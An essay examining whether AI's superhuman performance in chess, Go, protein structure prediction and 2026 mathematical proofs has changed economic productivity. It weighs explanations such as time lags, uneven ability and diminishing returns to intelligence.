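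For ordinary work, reliability may matter more than exceptional ability. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs another $10, and one attempt in five fails, so the person has to do the task for $100. The average cost is $10 + $10 + $20, or $40, which saves 60 percent even though the AI is much less reliable than the person. But if one attempt in twenty also contains a mistake that the checker misses and that costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost rises to $90 and the saving falls to 10 percent.

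## Does surpassing the best humans in one field change the economy?

Surpassing the best humans in one field has not been enough to transform the economy, at least within a few years. An IBM computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Since 2020, AI has predicted the shapes of proteins better than any person could, and in 2026 it settled mathematical problems that experts had failed to settle for generations. Yet US productivity in late 2026 was growing at close to its usual rate. This is evidence against the idea that exceptional ability alone brings rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the most impressive results are only weeks old.

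Chess and Go are poor tests because very few people earn a living by choosing moves. If a machine does a job for free, the direct saving can't exceed what people used to pay for it. The indirect effect may be larger. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, later built AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is a better test because biologists had spent decades and a lot of money on the same problem.

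### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, or structure. Its structure affects what it does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), finding one structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted structures from amino acid sequences almost as accurately as experiments do. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the system, said "It will change everything." DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions in July 2021 and later more than 200 million, all free.

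At $100,000 each, 200 million experimental structures would have cost $20 trillion, more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. The predictions were not worth that much, because nobody was studying most of these proteins. Hill and Stein used a curated database of more than 500,000 of the more important ones. Even among those, only 14 percent were the subject of any paper between 2017 and 2024, not counting papers that reported a structure.

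Hill and Stein looked for AlphaFold's effects at three stages between a structure and a drug:

| Stage | Change after July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Experiments to find structures | No noticeable change in the number of structures |
| Other research on proteins with no earlier structure | 16–25% more, relative to proteins that already had one (35–40% more by 2024) |
| Early laboratory tests of possible drugs on those proteins | No detectable change by 2024 |

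Structural biologists kept doing experiments after AlphaFold, but it made some of them easier. Most fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. It helps to start from the structure of a similar protein, and since 2021 they have been able to start from a predicted structure instead. For proteins unlike any already solved, the share of structures solved using a starting model rose from just under half by 21 percentage points.

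Biologists have good reasons to keep experimenting. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while biologists often want its shape when attached to a drug or another protein. But specialists may also prefer to continue the work they are good at, even where it no longer adds much.

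The increase in other research is convincing evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study. Its predictions added far more new information about the 92 percent of proteins in the database that had no experimental structure than about the 8 percent that already had one. Before AlphaFold, research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

This comparison can't show how much research grew in total. The solved proteins were few, but each had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, so roughly half of all the papers were about unsolved proteins. Total output rose by about 8 to 12 percent if work on the solved proteins continued as before, but it did not rise if biologists merely switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

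The lack of any change in drug testing is more surprising. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so one of the first steps in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules attach to that protein. The estimate of the effect on testing is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein doubt that biologists have already solved the structures of all the useful proteins. They cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, of which approved drugs use only about 15 percent. They think it more likely that knowing a protein's structure is not enough. Researchers must also find out what the protein does and show that it matters in a disease, which takes long experiments on cells and animals.

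Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology and found larger effects. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite this group or its work, but other leading methods in the field had a similar advantage.

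A 45 percent increase among users is hard to reconcile with a flat total. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, as another study cited by Hill and Stein found. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but matching can't remove every difference. Innovation Growth Lab's commentary on the study described the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed".

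AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no drug that AI discovered or designed as having full US approval as of October 2026. Regulators should decide on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as an AI-discovered or AI-designed drug because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The tracker gives typical pass rates of 70 percent for the first phase of trials, 33 percent for the second and 25 to 30 percent for the third. Together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. The phases can take more than six years, so a good drug that entered trials in 2022 might still be in them.

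Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has moved more slowly than it hoped. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). The company raised another $5 billion on 17 November, but pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reports that it still had no drug in trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says its preclinical results are positive.

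### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI's progress in mathematics has been much faster. Four results from 2026 stand out, and people guided the work to very different degrees.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only a little faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. A researcher ran the model and two mathematicians checked its work, but the paper has no human authors, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

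On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who had also announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. He had worked on the proof with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

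Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent, a quantity closely related to its determinant, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

On 4 December, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model found spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It gave two proofs, one of which the proof checker Lean has verified. The other follows a research programme that people had already developed. It uses a tool that Morrison and two colleagues had defined, according to Morrison (2026) in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*

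The best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so AI has surpassed them in at least this sense. It is less clear that it had deeper ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model behind the unit distance result invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". An article from the Mathematical Association of America attributes the result to the fact that the model supposed Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be famous. Within weeks, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin had improved the result by showing that ε can be more than 0.014.

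Persistence of this kind is more like a large amount of good expert work than a flash of genius. But the Riemann proof shows that some problems still benefited from an expert's direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

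Mathematicians may also be slow to understand a proof after it is found. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through two separately written checkers, which found no errors. He is also using AI models to help write an account that people can follow. His working draft of 22 November is 265 pages and still leaves the proof's main inequality unproved, so mathematicians may take years to learn techniques from it that they can apply to other problems.

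### The economy in late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. Annual growth averaged about 1.9 percent from 1988 to 2022. Transformative AI would at least triple total factor productivity's usual contribution of 0.8 percentage points a year, which would raise that average to at least 3.5 percent, even with no extra investment.

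Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported an effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

The productivity figure covers July to September, and McKinsey published its survey in August, so neither can reflect the proofs of November and December. They do show that several years of superhuman protein prediction, and several months of AI that could solve an 80-year-old geometry problem, had not visibly changed the economy as a whole.

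### Why so little has changed

Some of the effects have not had time to appear. Steam power had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention, and research on proteins that AlphaFold made accessible was still growing in 2024. The biology writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Noahpinion, blames governance and other frictions for the slow response to AI. But more time will not help an advance that has nothing to contribute to the economy, and chess remains economically unimportant after almost thirty years of superhuman play.

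Many of the mathematical results also have little economic use. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms something that most mathematicians already believed, and results about four-dimensional spheres have no obvious commercial use. Even results about practical subjects may change little. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mentions that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Engineers had used those equations to design aircraft for decades without a solution to the problem. Pure mathematics does sometimes become useful much later, as number theory did in encryption.

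This explains why the proofs are worth little, but not why the ability to find them is also worth little. OpenAI says its unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model. A person who could do such mathematics would probably also be valuable to an engineering firm or a bank, so the model's lack of a comparable effect there needs explaining.

The most likely answer is that AI's ability is uneven. In mathematics, a model can try an idea immediately and a computer can check the result. Clifford Sosin, another writer Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI does so well at mathematics, coding and most administrative work because good answers there are relatively easy to find and verify. In other fields, better reasoning helps fill the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". AlphaFold, which is even more specialised, can predict a protein's shape but can't find out whether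 blocking that protein makes a mouse healthier.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, argues that new drugs increasingly come from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than elegant hypotheses, and expects robots to run laboratories day and night. If that is right, medicine needs AI that can do ordinary laboratory work in bulk more than it needs a better theorist. Albergotti names no particular drugs, so the argument is only a forecast.

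### Does intelligence have falling returns?

A more radical possibility is that intelligence above the human level isn't very useful. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI's abilities, proposed in March 2026 that intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and so has an upper limit. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder. He accepts that individual people are somewhat short of the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

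Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering errors that no intelligence can remove. If a forecaster's own mistakes are unrelated to the randomness of events, the typical size of the total error is

total error = √(u² + m²)

where u is the unavoidable error and m is the error due to the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose that chance events typically move a candidate's share of the vote by 3 percentage points, and that a good human forecaster's mistakes add an error of 1 point. The total error is √10, or about 3.16 points. A perfect forecaster would still be wrong by 3 points, so perfect intelligence would improve the forecast by only about 5 percent.

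Chess involves no chance, so u is zero and a machine can far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think relatively few real tasks are like that. They expect AI's advantage over teams of people using simple automated tools to be especially small in forecasting elections.

Forecasts of chaotic systems face a similar limit. If a small error in measuring the weather doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

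The margin between machines and people may also shrink as problems become more open-ended. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers, but by much less at chess, where they mostly choose openings that people had already used for decades. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, gives the example of Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would probably sound like any other fairly smart person when recommending a place for lunch.

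A mind can be close to perfect at each small step and still far from perfect at a long project. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish about one such project in 23,000, while someone with a 99.9 percent success rate per step would finish more than a third. *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes a related argument about planning. If a less able programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the whole project takes four times as long.

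The new results also show that people had not reached the limit in mathematics, since generations of experts with computers had left these problems open. Chollet could reply that the machines solved them through speed and stamina, as the MAA's account of the unit distance result suggests. He could then keep his view of intelligence, but he would be conceding that machines can achieve things that people with tools did not.

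Falling returns are plausible for forecasting elections or markets, where chance matters a lot. They are a weaker explanation for the state of the whole economy, because three-quarters of US businesses weren't using AI. Many of these businesses' problems, such as late deliveries and faulty software, have known solutions that somebody still has to carry out.

### What the next few years could show

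The four explanations are compatible, but each leads to different expectations for the period up to about 2030:

| Main reason for the small effect so far | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too little time | More drug tests on newly predicted proteins and more companies reporting higher profits, even if AI improves very little |
| Results with little economic use | No gain in productivity from further famous proofs, but clear gains where AI does equally well in a practical field such as designing materials |
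| Uneven ability | Sudden gains in one kind of work after another as AI becomes reliable at it, and little benefit from further progress in mathematics |
| Falling returns to intelligence | AI forecasts that level off near the accuracy of good human teams, with most economic gains coming from cheaper and more numerous AI |

It may be hard to separate the effects of time from those of better AI, since AI will improve as time passes. One way would be to follow companies that keep using the same model for several years. If their productivity kept rising, they would probably be learning to use an ability the model already had.

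Peak ability in one field is not enough to cause rapid economic change, since AI has reached it in chess, Go and protein structure prediction without causing such change. AlphaFold could still contribute to a large change over several decades, but it would also need much more biological research, many clinical trials and probably other kinds of AI.

Surpassing the best humans in one field has not yet been enough for AI to transform an economy, but this doesn't show whether peak ability is necessary. To find that out, we would need to see AI transform an economy and then check whether the AI responsible was better than the best humans. AI may lack only breadth and reliability, or it may also need exceptional ability in fields where it doesn't yet have it, such as choosing research questions or running large organisations. The clearest evidence against the need for peak ability would be a large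 and lasting rise in productivity in industries whose AI systems were no better than competent employees.
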